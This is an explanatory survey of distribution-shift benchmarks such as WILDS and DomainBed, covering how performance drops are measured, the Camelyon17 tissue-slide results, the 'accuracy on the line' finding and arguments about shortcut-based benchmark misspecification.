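Unlike DomainBed, WILDS consists entirely of shifts that a developer might meet in practice. Its ten datasets include tissue slides from five hospitals and a much larger collection of wildlife photos than Terra Incognita. Koh and colleagues also tried to work out how much of each performance drop comes from the shift itself. A model can do badly at a new hospital simply because the cases there are harder, and a more robust training method would not help with that.

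### Three conditions for admission

Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field and set three conditions for including a dataset in WILDS. The first is that a model trained in the ordinary way must perform much worse on out-of-distribution (OOD) data than on in-distribution (ID) data.

The second criterion is real-world relevance. WILDS judges the data, the task and the split between training and test separately, because any one of these can be unrealistic on its own. For example, a developer could train a pedestrian detector only on daytime photos and test it at night. The photos and the task would be realistic but the split would not, since any sensible training set would include night photos. DomainBed's cartoons have a similar weakness.

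The third condition, which Koh and colleagues call leverage, is that the training data must give a model a way to learn to handle the shift. Each dataset therefore has training examples from several domains, each labelled with its domain. For instance, hospitals stain tissue slides differently, so a model trained on slides from three hospitals could learn that the exact colour of the stain has nothing to do with cancer.

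WILDS examined other datasets with realistic shifts but left them out because performance dropped only slightly. It therefore can't show how often a new site or a later year harms performance.

### The ten datasets

| Dataset | Input | Label | Domains | Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Wildlife camera photo | Species (182 classes) | 323 cameras | Macro F1 | New domains |
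| Camelyon17 | Patch of a tissue slide | Tumour or not | 5 hospitals | Accuracy | New domains |
| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells | Genetic treatment (1,139 classes) | 51 experimental batches | Accuracy | New domains |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecule, as a graph | Results of 128 laboratory tests | 120,084 molecular scaffolds | Average precision | New domains |
| GlobalWheat | Photo of a wheat field | Boxes around wheat heads | 47 photo sessions | Accuracy, averaged over sessions | New domains |
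| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | 16 groups (8 identities, toxic or not) | Accuracy in the worst group | Subpopulations |
| FMoW | Satellite image | Land use (62 classes) | 16 years × 5 regions | Accuracy in the worst region | Both |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Wealth index | 23 countries × urban or rural | Correlation, the lower of urban and rural | Both |
| Amazon | Product review | Stars, 1 to 5 | 3,920 reviewers | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | Both |
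| Py150 | Python code | Next token | 8,421 code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | Both |

(The number of Amazon reviewers is from Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. The original paper's overview gives 2,586, which seems to leave out one of the three groups of reviewers.)

WILDS chooses a metric for each dataset to suit how the model would be used, so its scores cannot be meaningfully averaged across datasets as DomainBed's can. About a third of the wildlife photos contain no animal, and a model could get high accuracy by recognising empty frames and common species. WILDS therefore uses macro F1 for this dataset. For each species, the F1 score combines the share of its photos that the model finds with the share of the model's identifications of that species that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores over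 species, so a rare cat counts as much as a common turkey. In Py150, the metric covers only class and method names, because programmers mostly use code completion for those and punctuation is easy to predict.

The last column of the table depends on how the domain weights in the mixture formula differ between training and test. In Camelyon17, the test hospital has a weight of 0 in training and 1 in the test. In CivilComments, every group has some weight in training, but comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data. The metric puts all the weight on the group where the model performs worst. FMoW has both unseen and underrepresented domains. Its training images date from before 2013 and its test images from 2016 or later, so the test years have no weight in training, and Africa has only a small weight.

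Two shifts together can lower accuracy much more than either alone. On FMoW images from the training years, ERM got 69.1% in Africa, better than in Europe, Asia or the Americas. On images from later years, it got only 32.3% in Africa, although its average over all regions fell only from 59.7% to 53.0%. Comparing regions only within the training years, or comparing years only by the overall average, would have missed the drop in Africa.

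### Measuring a drop on the same test data

Researchers usually measure a performance drop by subtracting a model's score on the new domain from its score on held-back data from its training domains. Koh and colleagues object that the two scores come from different data, which may differ in difficulty. In GlobalWheat, the training photos come from Europe and the test photos from North America and Australia. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded wheat heads are harder to tell apart. Even a model trained on the test regions might score lower there than a model trained on European photos scores in Europe.

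The remedy is to keep the test data fixed and change the training data. One model trains only on the old domains, and the other also trains on data from the new one. The second is a target-trained reference model, and the difference between their scores is the cost of not having seen the new domain. (Papers often call such a model an oracle. This is different from DomainBed's oracle rule, which uses test-domain labels only to choose a model.)

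For five of the datasets, Koh and colleagues measured the gap in both ways:

| Dataset | Gap from testing on different data | Gap with a target-trained reference model |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat | 25.9 | 13.7 |
| FMoW | 26.0 | 16.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 22.9 | 11.9 |
| RxRx1 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| PovertyMap (correlation) | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The usual method roughly doubles the apparent performance drop from the shift for wheat and tissue slides, but it understates the drop for RxRx1. The held-back images from RxRx1's training batches include more of a rare cell type on which models perform worse.

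The wheat results also vary widely within the test set. At a site in Saskatchewan, the European model scored 77.1 and the reference model 78.3, so the shift lowered the score by only 1.2 points. In one session at a site in Arizona, the European model scored 16.0 and the reference model only 34.7, because the photos had strong contrast and leaves hid some of the wheat heads. Most of the errors there would remain even with local training data.

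### Five comparisons and their weaknesses

Training a reference model on the test domain requires labelled data from that domain, which is often scarce. Koh and colleagues therefore describe five ways to obtain an in-distribution (ID) score.

| Comparison | Reference model trains on | Test data for the ID score | What it fails to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test domains only | Test domains | The amount of training data, unless the test domains supply as much as the training domains do |
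| Mixed-to-test | Training and test domains | Test domains | The need to fit both distributions at once, which can lower the ID score |
| Train-to-train | Training domains | Held-back data from the training domains | Differences in difficulty between old and new domains |
| Average | The usual training set | All groups together, compared with the worst group | Differences in difficulty between groups, and chance |
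| Random split | A random part of all the data | Another random part | Differences in difficulty, since the test set is no longer the official one |

Test-to-test is the cleanest comparison, but none of the ten datasets has enough data from its test domains to allow it. Mixed-to-test is the next best. For GlobalWheat, Koh and colleagues moved half of each test session into the training set and removed the same number of European photos. They then tested the model trained on this mixed set and the one trained on the original set on the other half. A good mixed-to-test score also shows that one model can fit the old and new domains together. If no model could, a better training method would be unlikely to close the gap.

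The train-to-train comparison is reasonable when there are many domains and the test domains are chosen at random, as with iWildCam's cameras and Py150's repositories. It is much weaker with a handful of hospitals, because one unusual hospital can account for the whole difference.

Chance also inflates the gap when results are compared with the average. On Amazon, ERM was right about 71.9% of reviews overall and 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, an official gap of 18.1 points. But the test set has only 75 reviews per person, so some people would get poor results by luck. Koh and colleagues calculated that if the model were equally accurate for everybody, the 10th-percentile reviewer would still be at 65.4%, so chance alone would produce about 6.5 points of the gap. Moving from known to unknown reviewers lowered the 10th percentile by only 3.5 points, from 57.3% to 53.8%. The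 Amazon gap therefore reflects differences between reviewers more than the fact that the test reviewers are new.

### Camelyon17: tissue slides from five hospitals

Camelyon17, the one clinical dataset in WILDS, contains lymph node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals, ten slides from each. Pathologists had marked the tumours by hand. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches 96 pixels square, and the model predicts whether the central part of a patch contains any tumour. In each split, half of the patches have tumour in the central part.

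| Split | Source | Patches | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three hospitals, 30 slides | 302,436 | – |
| ID validation | The same 30 slides | 33,560 | 93.2% |
| OOD validation | Fourth hospital, 10 slides | 34,904 | 84.9% |
| OOD test | Fifth hospital, 10 slides | 85,054 | 70.3% |

The official drop in accuracy is 22.9 points, from 93.2% to 70.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so at the fifth hospital the model loses more than half of its advantage over chance.

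The comparison is train-to-train and has several weaknesses. The ID patches come from the same slides the model trained on, and neighbouring patches overlap by two-thirds, so some ID patches probably share pixels with training patches. The 93.2% therefore measures accuracy on familiar slides, and patches from a new patient at one of the same three hospitals might well be harder to classify. Koh and colleagues also picked the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most different. The drop at the fourth hospital was only 8.3 points, though this somewhat understates the drop because they used that hospital to decide when to stop training.

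WILDS also reports a mixed-to-test comparison, in which one of the fifth hospital's ten slides is moved into the training set and the other nine are used for testing. Accuracy on those nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Neither model saw the nine slides in training, so this comparison avoids the problem of familiar slides and is better evidence that the hospital matters. It probably understates the effect, because the reference model trained on only one slide from that hospital.

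That slide supplied less than 2% of the training patches but added about 12 points. None of the specialised training methods came close to this gain. As with the locally tuned version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a small amount of labelled local data can improve performance more than a sophisticated method that uses none.

The results also vary widely between runs. Koh and colleagues trained each method ten times with different random seeds:

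| Method | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital | Standard deviation at the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9 | 70.3 | 6.4 |
| Group DRO | 85.5 | 68.4 | 7.3 |
| IRM | 86.2 | 64.2 | 8.1 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 59.5 | 7.7 |

With a standard deviation of 6.4 points, two runs of the same ERM code should differ by about seven points on average. A single run is almost useless for comparing methods, so the Camelyon17 leaderboard requires ten. With ten runs, the standard error of each mean is between 2.0 and 2.6 points. CORAL's 10.8-point deficit relative to ERM is probably real, IRM's 6.1-point deficit is borderline, and Group DRO's 1.9-point deficit could easily be due to chance.

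All three specialised methods did slightly better than ERM at the fourth hospital and worse at the fifth. Testing a medical model at one outside hospital is common practice, but a developer who had tested only at the fourth would have ranked these methods and ERM in the wrong order. Some runs did well at both hospitals, but Koh and colleagues found no reliable way to identify them from the training and validation data.

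The size of the drop also depends on which techniques the benchmark allows. Earlier work on the same slides traced most of the variation to staining, and found that randomly changing the stain colours during training could close the gap on a similar dataset. Koh and colleagues keep a separate leaderboard track for such techniques. The main track excludes them, along with pretrained networks, because it is meant to test general methods. The 70.3% figure is therefore not an estimate of what a competent pathology laboratory could achieve.

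### Results across the suite

| Dataset | ID comparison | ID score | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
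| CivilComments | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

(The last four columns are OOD scores. For GlobalWheat, the ID score comes from half of the test photos, on which ERM scored 49.6.)

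ERM has the best OOD score on eight of the ten datasets. CORAL is slightly ahead on iWildCam, and all three specialised methods are well ahead on CivilComments. This agrees with DomainBed's main finding, on far more varied data.

CivilComments is the only dataset that tests subpopulation shift alone, which is the problem Group DRO was designed for. However, Group DRO's objective may not explain its improvement over ERM. Most comments are not toxic, and ERM does poorly on the toxic minority. When Koh and colleagues changed only the balance of the training data, showing the model equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, accuracy in the worst group rose from 56.0% to 69.2%, close to Group DRO's 70.0%. CORAL and IRM used similar rebalancing and scored lower than rebalancing alone, so their penalties probably contributed nothing. The gain came with a drop of about two points in average accuracy.

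On some datasets the specialised methods performed poorly even without a domain shift. On the training molecules of OGB-MolPCBA, ERM reached an average precision of 36.1, CORAL 20.0 and IRM 15.9. These methods estimate how features are distributed within each domain, which is difficult here because each domain is a scaffold (a group of molecules with a similar structure) with only about eight training molecules. A hospital with thousands of patients would not pose this difficulty.

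The tuning also favours ERM. Koh and colleagues generally chose the learning rate and other common settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods, whereas DomainBed tuned each method's settings separately. They then tried three penalty weights for CORAL and four for IRM, and left Group DRO's step size at its default. For most datasets, the smallest penalty weight they tried was selected, which suggests that an even smaller one, or none at all, might have done better. The results are good evidence that these methods don't work off the shelf, but weaker evidence that they can't work.

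### Which data should choose the model

DomainBed and WILDS give opposite advice on model selection. In DomainBed, ERM did better with validation on the training domains than with leave-one-domain-out selection. WILDS instead reserves some domains for validation only, such as Camelyon17's fourth hospital. Koh and colleagues use them both to choose hyperparameters and to decide when to stop training. They compared this rule with validation on the training domains for six datasets:

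| Dataset | OOD score, chosen on training domains | OOD score, chosen on separate domains |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 65.8 | 70.3 |
| FMoW | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 67.9 |

Validating on separate domains worked as well or better every time, but the differences are small except on Camelyon17, where the noise is also largest. The choice has a bigger effect on Camelyon17's ID score, which is 98.7% with validation on the training hospitals and 93.2% with validation on the fourth hospital. The official gap of 22.9 points would be 32.9 with validation on the training hospitals, so a reported drop depends partly on how the developer chose the model.

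Koh and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement with DomainBed. The first is that WILDS usually has many more domains, while DomainBed has a few that can be very different from each other, such as cartoons and photos. The second is that the two benchmarks use different procedures.

The wildlife datasets give some support to the first explanation. On Terra Incognita, which has only four camera sites, leave-one-domain-out selection lowered ERM's score by almost five points. On iWildCam, which has 243 cameras for training and 32 for validation, selecting models on the separate validation cameras gave a slightly better result. The task is much the same in both, so the number of sites may well matter. With only three training sites, performance on one left-out site is a poor guide to performance on another.

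The difference in procedure probably matters too. DomainBed's rule ends by training a new network, whereas WILDS tests the network that did best on the validation domains. This is a cleaner test of that particular network, but the validation domains never contribute to training. That is a small loss with 323 cameras, but for Camelyon17 it means giving up one hospital in five. Neither team has tried the other's exact procedure on its own data, so the cause of the disagreement is still unknown.

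### Datasets that did not qualify

Koh and colleagues also published results for datasets that they rejected, some of which showed hardly any drop. They trained a model on street photos from New York to recognise which of nine kinds of object, such as cars and traffic lights, were present. It was 87.9% accurate on new photos from New York and 86.9% on photos from California. Another model, trained on both day and night photos, did slightly better on a test set without daytime photos (89.7%) than on a mixed one (87.1%). Other researchers had found larger drops on the same photos when the model had to draw the outlines of objects, so the harm from a shift depends on the task as well as the data.

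Product reviews were similarly stable over time. A model trained on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 scored at most 1.1 points lower on reviews from 2014 to 2018 than a model trained on the later years. For Yelp reviews, the largest difference was about three points.

A model trained on New York police records performed much worse for Black pedestrians than for white pedestrians, but the disparity turned out not to come from a shift. The model predicted whether a pedestrian whom the police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. (Koh and colleagues oppose the policy behind these stops and used the data only as an example.) At a threshold where the model found 60% of all weapons, 36.2% of the white pedestrians it flagged had a weapon, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians. If the cause had been too little relevant training data, a model trained only on stops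 of Black pedestrians should have done better for them, but it scored 13.1%. The records probably contain less useful information about those stops, perhaps because of biased policing, and a different training method can't add that information.

The last rejected dataset was too difficult even without a shift. It concerns proteins that attach to DNA and switch genes on or off, and the task is to predict where they attach in a new type of cell. For a protein called JUND, the average precision was:

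| Training cells | Test cells | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| One cell type | The same type | 62.4 |
| Several cell types | The same types | 54.1 |
| Several cell types | A new type | 42.9 |

The drop from 54.1 to 42.9 may not be due only to poor generalisation. The model already did worse when it had to fit several known cell types at once, so either the network was too limited or the inputs lacked the necessary information. Results also varied a lot between runs.

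A second protein, MAX, shows how misleading a train-to-train comparison can be. When liver cells were held out, the model scored 68.3 on the training cell types and 45.0 on liver, a gap of 23.3 points. A model trained on liver cells reached only 57.6 on liver. Almost half of the gap arose because the liver data are noisier and so harder to predict.

### Unlabelled data in WILDS 2.0

Hospitals and field stations often have plenty of data but few labels, because labelling takes an expert's time. In December 2021, Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS 2.0, which adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. Depending on the dataset, these examples come from the training domains, the validation domains, the test domains or extra domains with no labels. Camelyon17 gained about 1.8 million patches from the three training hospitals and 600,000 each from the fourth and fifth.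 A method that trains on patches from the fifth hospital, which is the test domain, is a domain adaptation method.

Two WILDS datasets have no added unlabelled data. In Py150, the label is the next piece of code, so unlabelled code doesn't exist. For RxRx1's genetic experiments, unlabelled images are not usually available.

Sagawa and colleagues tested three families of methods. The first, which includes CORAL and DANN, uses the unlabelled data to make features more alike across domains. Self-training methods have a model label this data and then train on its own labels. Self-supervised pretraining first trains the network on a task that needs no labels, such as filling in missing words.

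Many of these methods did no better than ERM on the labelled data alone, and the only clear successes were on Camelyon17 and FMoW. The successful methods relied heavily on data augmentation, which alters an image without changing its label, for example by cropping it or shifting its colours. Augmentation is much less well developed for text and molecules. Self-training also has no simple equivalent for predicting a number, as PovertyMap requires. Further pretraining on unlabelled text didn't help on the text datasets, although it had in earlier work by others.

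Patient records would probably be closer to the text and molecules than to the images. A slide of cancerous tissue still shows cancer if its colours change slightly, but a small change in a lactate or potassium result can reflect a real change in the patient's risk.

### WILDS in 2026

The suite has hardly changed since then. In 2026, the WILDS website still presents version 2.0, and its *Get started* page lists the same ten datasets. The code was last changed in January 2024, according to an Ecosyste.ms record from spring 2025.

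Version 2.0 of WILDS left the labelled data and metrics unchanged, so scores from 2021 and 2026 are directly comparable. The main leaderboard is for methods that use the standard data and default networks, while a separate one takes entries with other networks or outside data. But the default networks, such as DenseNet-121 for tissue slides and DistilBERT for text, were already ordinary choices in 2021. A result on the main leaderboard can show that one training method is better than another on those networks, but it is a poor guide to how a current model would perform under the same shift.

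## What a high benchmark score shows

Developers who use DomainBed or WILDS usually want to know whether a model will work in a domain that neither covers. The scores help only if good results carry over from the tested domains to others. Some research suggests that they do, since in many datasets the models that do best on familiar data also do best on unfamiliar data. But the pattern has exceptions, and it may partly reflect which shifts the benchmarks contain.

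### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-back data from its training distribution and on data from a second distribution, then plotted one accuracy against the other. On most of the datasets, the points fell close to a straight line. Older theory only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, so the points could have formed a wide cloud instead.

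The line is straight on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2, so the scale spreads out accuracies near 100%. Suppose the line passes through 0 with a slope of 0.7. Then the predicted OOD accuracy is 81.5% for a model with 90% ID accuracy, 87.5% for one with 95%, and 94.8% for one with 99%.

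In this selection of results, R² is the share of the variation in OOD performance that the line accounts for:

| Training data | OOD test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photos from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
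| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the network size, training for longer or adding training data moved a model along the line relating in-distribution (ID) accuracy to out-of-distribution accuracy, but not off it. If this held everywhere, a developer could maximise ID accuracy and expect the best available result in a new domain.

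Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why the line appears. Each class is a round cloud of points in a high-dimensional space. In the new domain, the distance between the clouds shrinks by a factor α, their spread grows by a factor γ, and their centres also move in a random direction. In such a space, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction a classifier relies on, so this movement barely affects any of the models. The result is a line with slope α/γ. The argument assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the models learned, so it fails if a new hospital changes the feature that a model relies on.

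### Exceptions, including Camelyon17

When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test photos, the relationship between models' accuracy on the original photos and on the noisy ones weakened to an R² of 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the photos, R² rose to 0.93, as their theory predicts.

The tissue slides of Camelyon17 are a more important exception for medicine. Models with about 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% at the unseen hospital. The variation remained high when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

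Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can be inversely related on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. Among models built on the same network, those with higher ID accuracy usually had lower OOD accuracy. They also trained a second set of models with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features from each other. These models covered a wider range and showed the trend more clearly. Their ID and OOD accuracy rose together up to a point, after which OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy kept rising.

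Earlier studies could have missed the downward trends between ID and OOD accuracy because of the models they chose. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models trained for ten passes over the data, the trends disappeared. The points formed a vertical line because the models had similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy.

One dataset can't show how common inverse trends are, and the in-distribution differences among the ordinary models were small. Some of the extra in-distribution accuracy may also come from familiarity with the training slides. Still, the finding is consistent with WILDS, where validating at a separate hospital led to better Camelyon17 models than validating at the training hospitals.

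### When a test can reward ignoring a shortcut

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that helps predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, the ones who need the diagnosis.

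Many of the specialised training methods in DomainBed are designed to remove shortcuts, but they rarely beat ERM. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the tests are at fault. In their view, most test domains don't change the shortcuts in a way that hurts models relying on them, so ignoring the shortcuts doesn't improve a model's score. They call such a benchmark misspecified.

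The argument compares a model that uses every helpful feature in the training data with one that uses only features whose relation to the label is stable. Removing shortcuts can improve the score on a test domain only if the second model does better there. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper from the same project, the second model does better when the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses in the new domain, or when the shortcut's signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

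An invented example with two features shows how weak is weak enough. Half of the patients have a collapsed lung. At every hospital, a lung feature averages +1 in these patients and −1 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. In the training data, a tube feature has the same averages and standard deviation, and its noise is independent of the lung feature's.

1. A model that uses only the lung feature predicts a collapsed lung when the feature is above 0. It is right in Φ(1) = 84.1% of cases everywhere.
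2. The best model for the training data adds the two features. Their sum averages +2 or −2 with a standard deviation of √2, so this model is right in Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% of cases.
3. At a new hospital, the tube feature averages +b in patients with a collapsed lung and −b in the others. The second model's accuracy there is $\Phi\big((1+b)/\sqrt{2}\big)$.
4. The lung-only model is better if (1 + b)/√2 is less than 1, which means that b must be below √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

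| Tube signal at the new hospital (b) | Lung only | Lung and tube |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 80.2% |
| 0 (no information) | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The tube feature can lose half its strength and the model that uses it still wins. At b = 0.5, that model loses 6.5 points in the move to the new hospital, so a benchmark could report a real performance drop and still rank the shortcut model first. (Extra noise has a similar effect. With b unchanged at 1, the lung-only model wins once the tube feature's standard deviation exceeds √3, or about 1.7.)

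In this example, accuracy on the line depends on whether the tube signal stays the same at the new hospital. As models give the tube feature more weight, from none up to the same as the lung feature, their ID accuracy rises from 84.1% to 92.1%. If the tube signal is unchanged at the new hospital, OOD accuracy also rises. If the signal reverses, OOD accuracy falls from 84.1% to 50%. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove more generally that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, so they treat a rising line as a sign of misspecification.

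That sign is less reliable in practice than in theory. If every tested model relied equally on the tube and differed only in how well it read the lung, both accuracies would rise together even if the tube signal were reversed. The result depends on which models the researchers include, as it does with Camelyon17. The absence of a line also doesn't prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts, since plain noise was enough to break the line on CIFAR-10.

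### Which datasets meet the condition

Colored MNIST meets this condition when the −90% domain is held out for testing, because the link between colour and label reverses there. *OoD-Bench* (2022) had already distinguished this kind of change, which it calls correlation shift, from diversity shift, in which the new domain contains new kinds of input. Most researchers who use DomainBed today leave out Colored MNIST.

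Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined leading datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still show accuracy on the line, meaning that models' out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rises linearly with their in-distribution (ID) accuracy. In a follow-up study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that this trend across a whole test set can hide large groups of examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one classified correctly. They then searched for the subset of examples on which higher ID accuracy was most strongly associated with lower OOD accuracy. They used some of the models to find the subset and others to check it, to guard against chance patterns.

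The table's last column gives the largest subset found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The FMoW and iWildCam results are from Miller and colleagues.

| Dataset (hidden domain) | Trend on the whole test set | Share of test set where better models do worse |
|---|---|---|
| PACS (sketches) | Rising | 6% |
| VLCS (LabelMe) | Rising | 30% |
| Terra Incognita (one camera site) | Rising | 25% |
| FMoW | Rising | – |
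| iWildCam | Rising | – |
| Camelyon17 (fourth hospital) | Rising | 27% |
| Camelyon17 (fifth hospital) | Rising | 41% |
| CivilComments | Rising | 47% |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | Rising | 77% |

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found a rising trend for Camelyon17, but Miller and colleagues found no clear line. The two studies used different models and different standards. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, although a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation.

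The chest X-rays are in neither DomainBed nor WILDS. The models were trained on four collections to detect whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images. Models that improved overall got worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the membrane around the lungs) or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the area around the heart). A hospital that chose the model with the best average accuracy could therefore get one that is worse for these patients.

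It is less clear how much worse, because a correlation gives the direction of a trend but not its size. Accuracy can fall by just half a point from the weakest model to the strongest and still produce a correlation of −0.6. The search also used the labels of the test images, so a developer could not have found these subsets before deployment, and the method is more useful for checking a benchmark than for choosing a model.

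### Replies to the misspecification argument

Whether a rising line is a defect depends on what the benchmark is for. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues point out in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) that features which don't cause the label can be stable across all the domains in a study. Symptoms don't cause an illness, for example, but a model that ignored them would lose valuable information.

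Machlanski and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 study by Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt, in which models that used every feature did better in new domains than models that used only causal features. That result seemed to contradict the theory behind invariant prediction. The reanalysis found that the relation to the outcome changed a lot between domains for many features labelled as causal, but barely changed for many of the others. In the group's own simulation, using every feature was better when the non-causal feature's relation to the outcome stayed the same, and using only the causal feature was better when that relation reversed. This agrees with the condition that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive, but it also means removing shortcuts is not always an improvement.

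A benchmark on which out-of-domain accuracy rises with in-domain accuracy may therefore be a fair test of average performance under ordinary shifts, but not a way to identify models that avoid shortcuts. Hospitals need a test that can do this to address the problem of models relying on chest tubes in X-rays. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest building such tests around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how features relate to labels.

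ERM's strong position has other possible explanations. Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, attribute the failure of specialised methods to the small number of training domains, and prove that low error in a new domain can require many training domains. Evidence from Colored MNIST partly supports this. When *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a −80% domain to the data, accuracy in the worst domain came much closer to the median. Adding a +70% domain didn't have this effect, so the kind of domain matters as well as the number.

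The amount of training data matters too. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared ERM and IRM with a model trained on grey images, using a version of Colored MNIST. With 500 training examples, ERM was 13 points behind the grey-image model (69% against 82%) and IRM was 10 points behind. With 2,000 examples, the gaps were 3 and 2 points. The paper argues that shifts like those in most of DomainBed are subtle and spread over many dimensions, which makes shortcuts harder to identify. If so, specialised methods would have little advantage even on a benchmark where relying on shortcuts lowered scores.

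### Pretraining and domains that are no longer new

DomainBed withholds the test domain only during the final stage of training. The network has usually been pretrained on ImageNet or a larger collection, which may contain similar pictures. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that the standard definition of domain generalisation does not mention pretrained weights, so information about the test domain can leak in through them.

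The paper proposes that researchers either train from scratch or pretrain without labels, and that they use several test domains instead of one. It reruns existing methods under these rules and publishes new leaderboards. Pretraining without labels prevents a network from learning what a sketch of a dog is called, but the network may still have seen many sketches. Training from scratch avoids both problems, but PACS has fewer than 10,000 images, and few developers would use a network trained on so little. Using several test domains seems easier to justify, given how differently methods ranked at Camelyon17's fourth and fifth hospitals.

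The effect of pretraining depends on the shift. Miller and colleagues compared networks trained from scratch with networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. On the satellite images, pretraining raised accuracy on both the original and the new domain, but left the models on the same line relating the two. On the wildlife photos, the pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet shows scenes from many angles, which helps with a new camera position but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above.

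ImageNet networks tested on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning had not adapted to either the old or the new test set. They still did worse on the new one, though the drop was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop therefore came from fitting the training data too closely, and part from harder test photos.

*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* reported much lower scores on images that fitted poorly with pretraining. It measured fit by how closely a pretrained network already matched an image to the name of its class. This measure predicted success better than whether the pretraining data contained similar-looking pictures. On the well-matched images, some methods outperformed a reference model trained on the hidden domain, so high scores there are weak evidence that a method can handle something new. However, the experiment filtered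 the test images and not the pretraining data. Well-matched images may also be clearer and easier, so the gap between the two groups can't be attributed entirely to leakage.

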